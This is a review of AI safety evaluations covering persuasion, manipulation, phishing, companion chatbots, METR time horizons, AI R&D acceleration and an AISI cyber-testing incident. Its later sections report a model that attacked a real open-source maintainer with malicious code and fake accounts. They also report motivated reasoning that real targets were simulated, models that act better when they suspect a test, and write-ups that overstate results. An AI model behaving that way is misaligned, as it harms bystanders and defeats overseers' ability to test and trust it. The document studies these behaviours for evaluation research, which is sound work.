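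The versions of the conversation that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, but with so few combinations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The second experiment provides better evidence. Information about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing opinions but the least effective for getting signatures, at 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a mixture of strategies.

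One explanation is that the two effects occurred in different people. The models mainly changed the opinions of people who did not already support the cause, and mainly got signatures from those who did. An experiment that measured only opinions would largely miss an AI system's ability to mobilise existing supporters.

### Attempts at manipulation and their success

These experiments count an honest argument and a dishonest trick the same way if both change someone's mind. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses a person's capacity to reason, and they measure attempts to manipulate separately from whether those attempts succeed. Their nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India.

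Participants discussed a public policy, divided a hypothetical sum between two investment funds, or chose between two food supplements. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- The model had a hidden goal, such as promoting the riskier fund, and instructions to use manipulative techniques.
- The model had the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive.
- Participants read cards that argued for one side, and did not use AI.

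An AI judge then searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the model's replies when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they did not. Yet participants in these two conditions did not differ significantly in their beliefs or actions on policy. Both groups changed their beliefs more often than the people who read cards, so most of the persuasion may have come from ordinary argument.

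The instruction to manipulate did, however, lead more people to strengthen their existing view about the investments and to switch their preferred supplement. Results also varied by country, and participants in India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer that tested only British people on politics could therefore miss a problem with financial advice in India.

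Appeals to fear and guilt were more common in conversations that failed to persuade. These appeals may have put people off, or the model may have used them because someone was already resisting. To tell which, researchers would have to randomise the use of each technique.

A model can attempt manipulation often without being good at it, and a very persuasive model can rarely use dishonest methods. Developers can count attempts to check whether training has discouraged manipulation, but only an experiment with people can measure how much those attempts affect them.

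### Phishing and scams

Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a link or revealing information, so clicks are an obvious outcome to count. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent simulated phishing emails to about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. The click rate was 3.9% for generic emails, 10.0% for emails personalised by AI using public information, and 24.2% for emails personalised by humans.

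A smaller experiment found no such human advantage. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 people in four groups. The click rate was 12% in the control group and 54% for both human experts and AI. If the groups were of equal size, the difference between the AI and expert click rates has a margin of error of about 28 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a large difference. Czybik and colleagues ran only free models on their own computers, with a simple web search, so a better-equipped attacker might have done better.

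Click rates alone understate how much AI helps scammers, because they leave out cost. AI personalisation cost Czybik and colleagues about $0.03 per email, or $0.30 per click. If a person can research and write ten personalised emails an hour, then at a click rate of 24.2% an hour's work produces 2.4 clicks. AI could get the same number for about $0.73.

How people come to take part in a study also affects what it can show. Carrier Management (2025) describes a test by Reuters and the researcher Fred Heiding in which about 11% of 108 older Americans clicked on AI-written scam emails. All the participants had volunteered, which may have made them more alert than usual.

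Many scams depend on weeks of conversation instead of one email. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) examines romance scams, in which criminals build trust before asking for money. Participants chatted for seven days with human operators and an AI model, without knowing that AI was involved. Afterwards, 46% complied with a request from the AI, compared with 18% who complied with one from the human operators. *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) examines phone scams, which have traditionally needed human callers.

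### Chatbots, loneliness and dependence

Emotional harm may take weeks or months to develop. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

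On average, participants in the trial became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change. A control group matters because loneliness can fall without a chatbot. In an earlier experiment, reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), loneliness fell over seven days among people who used an AI companion, but it also fell in the control group.

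People who used ChatGPT more in the four-week trial ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how long to chat, with averages ranging from 1 to 28 minutes a day. Although the researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and chatted more because of the breakup.

At the same level of use, people with a voice chatbot were less lonely than people with a text chatbot. But voice also made people use the chatbot more, with averages of 6.2 minutes a day for the expressive voice and 4.4 for text. Six minutes a day was therefore typical for someone using the expressive voice, but a text user who spent that long was unusually keen. Comparing people who used the chatbot for the same time means comparing different kinds of people, which random assignment was supposed to prevent.

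*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a later month-long trial, varied how much the AI sought a relationship with the user. It found that relationship-seeking AI briefly improved people's mood but had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health over the month. People stayed attached to it even as they enjoyed it less. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) comes closer to measuring the effect of having an AI companion at all, because it assigned people either to the companion app Replika or to an activity without AI.

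Longer studies have had to give up random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, another companion service, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because users spent less time with other people. The researchers adjusted for the 63% who dropped out, but they could not rule out that people whose lives were getting worse kept using their companions for comfort.

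### Simulated listeners and AI judges

Developers can't easily recruit thousands of people to test every interim version of a model, so some evaluators use a second model to play the listener and a third to judge the conversation.

Simulated listeners are best suited to measuring a model's willingness to attempt persuasion, because nobody has to change their mind for the test to work. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm, Godbout and colleagues (2025) used them to test whether models would try to persuade on harmful topics. Many did so frequently, even on subjects such as radicalisation. But simulated listeners can distort even these results. Akbulut and colleagues found higher rates of manipulative techniques in simulated conversations than in real ones, probably because simulated participants behaved differently.

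Evidence is mixed on whether simulated listeners can be used to measure successful persuasion. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) had the same AI persuader debate real people and simulated versions of them. An AI judge gave both sets of conversations similar scores, for example 7.85 with people and 7.50 with simulations. This suggests that the conversations looked alike to the judge, but it doesn't show that the real and simulated listeners changed their minds in the same cases.

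*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) made that more direct comparison, using 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. One reply in each pair had changed the poster's view and the other had not. Eight models each played the original poster and judged whether a reply had changed "their" view.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Because half the replies had succeeded, chance agreement was 50%. The best model, GPT-5.5, matched the human outcome 58.9% of the time:

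kappa = (0.589 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.178

The worst model scored 0.079, though people might also struggle to predict whether a stranger would change their mind. These low scores don't prove that simulations are useless for estimating averages, but the simulated averages were wrong too. Judging by the error rates that Chen and colleagues report, the replies would have persuaded about 80% of listeners played by a small Gemini model and 33% of those played by GLM-4.7, while the true figure was 50%. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to credibility, so they could mislead evaluators about which strategies work on people.

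Adding more simulated listeners would not necessarily help, because the models agreed with one another much more than with humans.

Training an automated judge on human results is more promising. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict changes in opinion, then used it to pick replies. The replies it picked from open models were more persuasive to new participants, which is good evidence that its predictions had some value, but the gain for leading models was only about 0.6 points. A judge trained on opinions might also predict actions poorly. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) combines experiments on 171 people with a simulator that updates a listener's beliefs after every message.

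### Paid attention, fading effects and rare harms

The political experiments measure the effect of a conversation once it happens, but most participants were paid to hold one that they might never have started otherwise. Forecasting an effect on an election therefore also requires an estimate of how many people would take part. If only 2% of voters would spend ten minutes discussing politics with a campaign's AI, even a 10-point shift in each of them would move average opinion among all voters by only 0.2 points.

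The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the comparison with expert persuaders, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 at a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. These results may not apply to people who talk to the same AI every day, since repeated conversations might renew or strengthen the effect.

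Ethical rules keep the stakes in these experiments low. Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds, supplements and charities in their studies and told participants so afterwards. They could test whether people would risk a small bonus, but not whether a model could persuade them to hand over their savings. The results could overstate the danger, because people may be more careful with larger sums, or understate it, because a real scammer can spend months on one victim.

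Averages can hide serious harm to a few people. In the trial of relationship-seeking AI, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. If one user in 100 got worse by one standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would fall by 0.01, well within that interval. At that rate, 100,000 of 10 million users would be worse off. A harm that affected one person in 1,000 would have a 37% chance of not appearing at all in a trial of 981 people. Researchers could look for such harms in records of real use or recruit people at higher risk, although deliberately exposing vulnerable people to a possible harm is hard to justify.

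### OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework

OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four categories of dangerous capability, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. It removed persuasion from the list in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which concentrates on new risks of severe harm. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

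According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's new framework covers a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Persuasion is clearly measurable. The argument for excluding it is that political opinion shifts by only a few points and most of the shift disappears within months, so the harm is neither severe nor irreversible. This argument is weaker for fraud, where a single success can cost someone their savings, and for close elections, which small shifts might decide.

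Some critics objected to the removal. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. Google, by contrast, included results from the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues in its safety framework report for Gemini 3 Pro.

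## Tests for risks in which AI acts without a human user

An uplift trial measures how much a model improves a human user's performance, so it cannot test for harm that an AI agent does without being asked. A study could find that novices gain nothing from a model without showing whether that model would attack a stranger's software if a company left it running overnight.

When an AI acts without a human user, evaluators have to test the model by itself. Agentic evaluations measure whether it can complete a harmful project. To learn whether it tends to start one (its "propensity" to do so), researchers put it in a situation where it could misbehave and record its actions. Even rare misbehaviour can matter. If a model tries something harmful in one of every 100,000 tasks and succeeds half the time, it will succeed about 50 times in 10 million tasks.

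Static question sets are a poor test of both an AI's ability to complete long projects and its tendencies. Long projects depend on noticing and fixing mistakes, which a question with a single answer doesn't test. Suppose an agent gets each of 200 steps right 99% of the time, and one uncorrected error ruins the project. It will finish about 13% of projects. A second agent that makes errors at the same rate but catches and fixes 90% of them will finish about 82%. An exam that tested each step separately would give both agents 99%. As for tendencies, a question set records only what a model says about a situation, which may differ from what it would do in that situation.

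### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how well agents handle long tasks. Its main figure is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes 50% of the time. AISI's horizon for cyber tasks is similar but uses 80%. An agent with an eight-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for eight hours, and it is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

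METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To find out how long most of them take, it pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the successful times. It then gives each task to the agent six times and fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

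Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is item response theory again, with the logarithm of t as the difficulty. If h is 8 hours and k is 1, the agent completes 89% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is two hours.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. It found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would have reached about 6 hours a year after o3's release. If it doubled every four months, it would have reached nearly 15 hours.

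The faster trend looks closer to what happened. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours, which suggests that the model was near or past that limit. METR had already enlarged the collection in January, and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. That is still few, and the strongest models of late 2026 are better than Mythos Preview, so the same tasks would measure them even less reliably. A short horizon used to be a reason to think that a model couldn't carry out a long project of its own, but the strongest models no longer have short horizons, just as they no longer get low scores on the virology test.

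A long horizon doesn't prove the opposite, though. Unlike most real work, METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that software can check. According to METR's *Notes*, its researchers found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code that passed the automatic tests on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. The human times also come from people new to the project, so an eight-hour task is roughly a day's work for a new hire, and someone who knows the code might finish it much sooner.

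The horizon is also an average over tasks that vary greatly in difficulty for a given model. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons differ even more between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer's screen and mouse. METR found similar exponential growth outside software, but the horizons themselves were of very different lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. An estimate from software tasks therefore can't be applied to other activities, such as running a fraud or managing a laboratory.

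Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says people often share the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR rejects that reading. For autonomous risk, even the choice of a 50% success rate is debatable. A system that could try the same thing a thousand times would be dangerous at a 1% success rate, while one with a single chance would need to be much more reliable. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result.

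### Do developers work faster with AI?

Models currently contribute to AI research mostly by helping human researchers, so an uplift trial can measure how much they help. If models come to do the research by themselves, such a trial will have no human users to study. Barnett and Thiergart are concerned that AI-driven research could improve models faster than human evaluators can work out what to test for.

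METR ran the best-known trial of the early stage in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects that they had worked on for years. METR randomised the tasks rather than the developers, so each developer did some tasks with AI and some without. As in a crossover trial, this design needs fewer participants to measure an effect. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

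The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, a Japanese article about the trial, quotes one participant's explanation. He compared the model to a button that might solve the whole problem at once, and that people keep pressing even if it works only 1% of the time. METR's researchers said they could not yet account for the gap between belief and result. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) treats the trial as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting, and the trial is poor evidence about today's agents. But it still shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all.

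In February, METR (2026) published data from a follow-up that began in August 2025. Developers from the first trial worked an estimated 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and newly recruited developers worked an estimated 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). But METR considered these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI.

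This probably made AI look less useful than it was. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other five. If the developer submits only the second five, the trial would find no effect. The people and tasks that would have shown the largest effect never entered the trial, whereas in the biology trials researchers worried that the control group would secretly use AI. METR thought it likely that developers gained more from AI than a year earlier, but could not say how much, and decided to redesign the experiment.

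Researchers have looked for measures that don't require anyone to give up AI, such as how much code people produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa argued from this in July 2026 that Anthropic's researchers were plausibly more than twice as productive, though he noted that some colleagues disagreed.

The amount of code alone can't show how much faster research has become, because writing code is only part of research. If coding took up half of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, the same work would take 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 of the original time, so the researcher would be about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's speed. Researchers can gain more by shifting towards work that uses more code, but one commenter replied that his team now tries more ideas and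 finds good ones about as often as before.

### Measuring acceleration inside a company

In autumn 2026, METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic from the inside. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, assesses whether the company's models are improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration is due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

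METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Its main evidence was that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

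METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the total was a doubling, other causes would have raised the pace to only 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. But it was comparing one company, Anthropic, before and after, without a control group, so it had to judge how much of the change AI caused, which a randomised trial would have measured.

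The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The 2025 trial gives good reason not to take such estimates at face value. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in May, citing its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Still, a 12-fold gain for individuals and a twofold gain in model progress could both be roughly right if much of a company's progress depends on things that AI doesn't speed up as much.

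Outsiders can't check most of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

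In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI tested the later stage, in which the model does the research alone. It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite running thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models' write-ups overstated their results, so grading the write-ups would have been misleading. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task. Once the answer to a test of invention becomes public, researchers need a new test based on another unpublished discovery.

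| Evidence | Result | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 trial | Tasks took 19% longer with AI | The effect of newer models |
| METR's follow-up | 18% faster (returning developers), 4% faster (new ones) | The effect on people and tasks that stayed out |
| Anthropic staff's own estimates | About 12 times as productive | Whether the staff are right |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Models improving about twice as fast | How much of this AI caused, except by judgement |
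| Epoch AI's test | 15% and 2% of a human method's gain | How much models help human researchers |

METR's doubling and Epoch AI's poor scores are compatible. Anthropic's researchers still choose the direction and can discard a model's bad ideas, whereas Epoch AI's models had to find and recognise a good idea by themselves. A company's research could therefore speed up greatly while models still fail every test of full automation. For a risk that depends on the pace of progress, the whole-company measure is the most relevant of the five, although it provides the weakest evidence about cause and is the hardest for outsiders to repeat.

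### An attack during a test

The clearest evidence on tendencies comes from an accident during AISI testing in July 2026. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, asking them to retrieve protected data from a practice network. In 10 runs, the agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model did this in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, as was then its normal practice, and Mythos 5's cyber safeguards were off.

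In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer was not involved in the test. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", so it may have mistakenly believed they weren't real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers stopped the run just before the attack and edited the summary to add evidence that both the maintainer and the internet were real. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the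 limits of the task.

With about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When the researchers let it continue, it attacked anyway, and did so in every sample even with 16 edits. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped most of the attacks, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

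Mythos 5 would therefore have given reassuring answers on a benchmark that tested whether it considered such an attack acceptable, even though it attacked. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that an attack would cause harm. The size of this gap between answers and behavior depended on the wording of the question, however. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in three models.

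Järviniemi and colleagues suspect Mythos 5 of "motivated reasoning". The model often argued that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the target was legitimate. If the model had merely been careless, some of its errors should have favoured the opposite conclusion. The researchers think training that rewards finishing tasks may be the cause, but they had no access to the training data needed to confirm this.

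The replay started from a point where Mythos 5 was already about to attack, so its results don't show how often models reach that point. Anthropic's own replay has the same limit. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

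For a broader measure, AISI built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each began after earlier attempts had failed and included a way to attack a party outside the task.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver an attack | Main stated reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
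| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it expected the attack to be too difficult, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might attack. Because low skill can look like good behaviour, a test of tendencies also needs a measure of capability. The models' reasons are taken from their own written reasoning, which may not be accurate.

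The meaning of a zero score also depends on the number of runs. The 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 implies roughly 300 runs or more. If Opus 5.5 also had 300 runs, its true rate in these scenarios could still be as high as 1%.

### When models recognise a test

A test can overestimate the danger if the model infers that its target is simulated, because it may then attack more readily than it would in real life. The test can also underestimate the danger, since a model may hold back if it infers that someone is testing its behaviour.

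AISI found both problems. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and fewer than 10% for the other models. This makes GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate hard to interpret, and AISI left the model out of the replay experiments.

Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it would respect its limits, in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. Anthropic's later models attacked far less but were also much more likely to suspect a test, which can lower the measured attack rate without changing how a model treats real work. Suppose a model attacks in 10% of the runs that it takes to be ordinary work and never attacks when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 2% of runs, evaluators will measure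 an attack rate of 9.8%. If its successor behaves in the same way but suspects a test in 90% of runs, they will measure 1%. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement in the newer Claude models came from greater suspicion of a test.

The problem extends beyond AISI's scenarios. In November 2026, METR reported on a study in which AI investigators examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap.

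When a model knows it is being tested, its good behaviour becomes less reliable as evidence than its bad behaviour. Barnett and Thiergart argued in 2024 that tempting a model to misbehave can reveal that it is misaligned but can never establish that it is safe. AISI likewise recommends treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model says it knows that nothing is real, because in the July incident Mythos 5 claimed that real people were simulated and attacked them. Models sometimes also claim that real situations are simulated in ordinary use.

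Evaluators can make their simulations more realistic, as AISI is trying to do, but better models will probably also get better at finding the flaws. The alternative is to study what models do in real work. When Anthropic examined earlier incidents from its own cybersecurity tests, it found biased reasoning like that of Mythos 5. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their best internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and information on how they used and monitored AI. Studying internal use matters because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, a misaligned model could do damage inside a company before anyone tests it for release. But records of real work cover only situations that have already come up, which may not include rare temptations.

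## Whether benchmark scores predict what people can do with AI

A benchmark takes hours to run and an uplift trial takes months, so evaluators would save a lot of time if they could predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. Developers already do this roughly when they add safeguards because a model did well on a virology test. The prediction is reliable only to the extent that models with higher scores also provide more uplift.

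### What proof would take

To show that a benchmark predicts uplift, researchers would need to measure several models' scores on the benchmark and the uplift each model gives people on a related task. They would have to keep the participants, time limits and control conditions similar for every model. They would then use the relation between scores and uplift to predict the result for a new model, and run another trial to test the prediction. Without that test, they could easily mistake a coincidence among a few models for a general pattern.

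Vaccaro and colleagues propose a regression for this purpose:

U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Here U is the uplift ratio, each B is a benchmark score, and each β is the change in uplift associated with one more point on that benchmark. They have not fitted the equation to data, and there are too few published trials to do it well. With five trials and five benchmarks, the equation would almost always fit perfectly, even if none of the benchmarks were related to uplift.

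Anthropic's trials come closest to a series comparing successive models on dangerous tasks. According to Vaccaro and colleagues' table of published results, people planning how to acquire a bioweapon scored 1.5 times as high as the control group when they used Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.7 times with Sonnet 4 and 2.5 times with Opus 4. On a task about reconstructing a virus, the ratios were 1.32 with Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 with Opus 4 and 1.97 with Opus 4.5. Stronger models gave more uplift in both series, as would be expected if benchmark scores predict uplift. But three models would fall into that order by chance one time in six. An earlier trial of bioweapon planning also found a ratio of 2.1 for Sonnet 3.7 instead of 1.5, a larger difference than the one between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

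Medical researchers have long experience with this problem. Finding out whether a drug saves lives takes years, so they often use a quicker measure that seems to go with survival, called a surrogate endpoint. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack patients with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats, so they expected the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial randomly assigned patients to one of the drugs or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 people taking the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%).

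Some heart drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, which were a sign of danger, but left patients worse off. A benchmark score could mislead in a similar way. A developer might raise it by training a model on similar questions, which would do little for users. Or a model might become much more useful by learning to ask people for missing details, with no change in its score. Because of cases like the heart drugs, medical researchers trust a surrogate measure only when many trials have shown that treatments which improve it also improve the outcome it stands in for. For AI, each model would count as one treatment.

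### Exam questions turned into conversations

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) compared models and their users on the same questions. They took 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and recruited 650 online workers for their main study. Each worker answered some questions alone and others with a chatbot, which ran either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Workers earned 10 cents for each correct answer. The researchers also asked each model every question 50 times.

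The table shows the share of correct answers when people could use the chatbot straight away.

| Subject | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | People without it | Llama alone | People with Llama | People without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 99% | 92% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 81% |
| High school maths | 85% | 70% | 41% | 64% | 62% | 45% |
| College maths | 73% | 52% | 28% | 41% | 46% | 40% |
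| Physics | 97% | 84% | 55% | 62% | 67% | 46% |
| Moral scenarios | 72% | 79% | 73% | 49% | 72% | 79% |

The two columns for people without AI should differ only by chance, but they are 12 points apart for college maths, so small differences in the table are weak evidence of a real effect.

The benchmark ranked the two models correctly but overstated the difference between them for users. GPT-4o alone scored an average of 25 points higher than Llama alone, but people using GPT-4o scored only 9 points higher than people using Llama. In another version of the experiment, where people tried each question unaided before turning to the chatbot, the gap between users was 5 points.

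The benchmark was worse at predicting which questions people would get right. Across questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculate that it would have been around 0.9 if users had performed as well as the model. The model's accuracy correlated even less with how much it improved users' accuracy, at about 0.26. This matters for misuse because evaluators want to know which steps of a project a model would help with, as well as whether it is better overall.

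Only 34% of conversations followed the pattern that a benchmark assumes, in which the person repeats the question almost exactly, the model answers, and the person submits that answer. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which people got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right by itself. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36% of them. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear one, often because the person had asked a slightly different question or left out a number.

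The website did not let people copy and paste the question, which probably widened the gap. Chang and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that real users usually have a question in mind rather than written out in front of them. That seems fair for a novice asking why their cells died, but less so for someone who can paste in an error message.

With Llama, a weak model, users were also more accurate than the model alone on 44% of questions. Sometimes they noticed a mistake, and sometimes their way of asking led the model to an answer it hadn't found before. A person and a model together can therefore do better than the model's low benchmark score, which makes the score less useful for ruling out danger. These improvements may be rarer on tasks where the user knows nothing, since people can't correct errors they don't notice.

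How evaluators run a benchmark also affects how well it predicts users' accuracy. When the models had to reply with a single letter, their scores differed from the users' accuracy by an average of 21 points. The average difference fell to 10 points when the models could answer freely, as in an ordinary chat, and a second model picked out the answer.

### Medical advice that people did not use

In ChatBench, people usually did better with AI than without it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) found no such benefit in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, an Oxford-led medical trial. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of medical problems. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups could each use one model (GPT-4o, Llama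 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

When the models received the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in at most 34.5% of cases, compared with 47% for the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while their users did so in at most 44.2%, no better than the control group.

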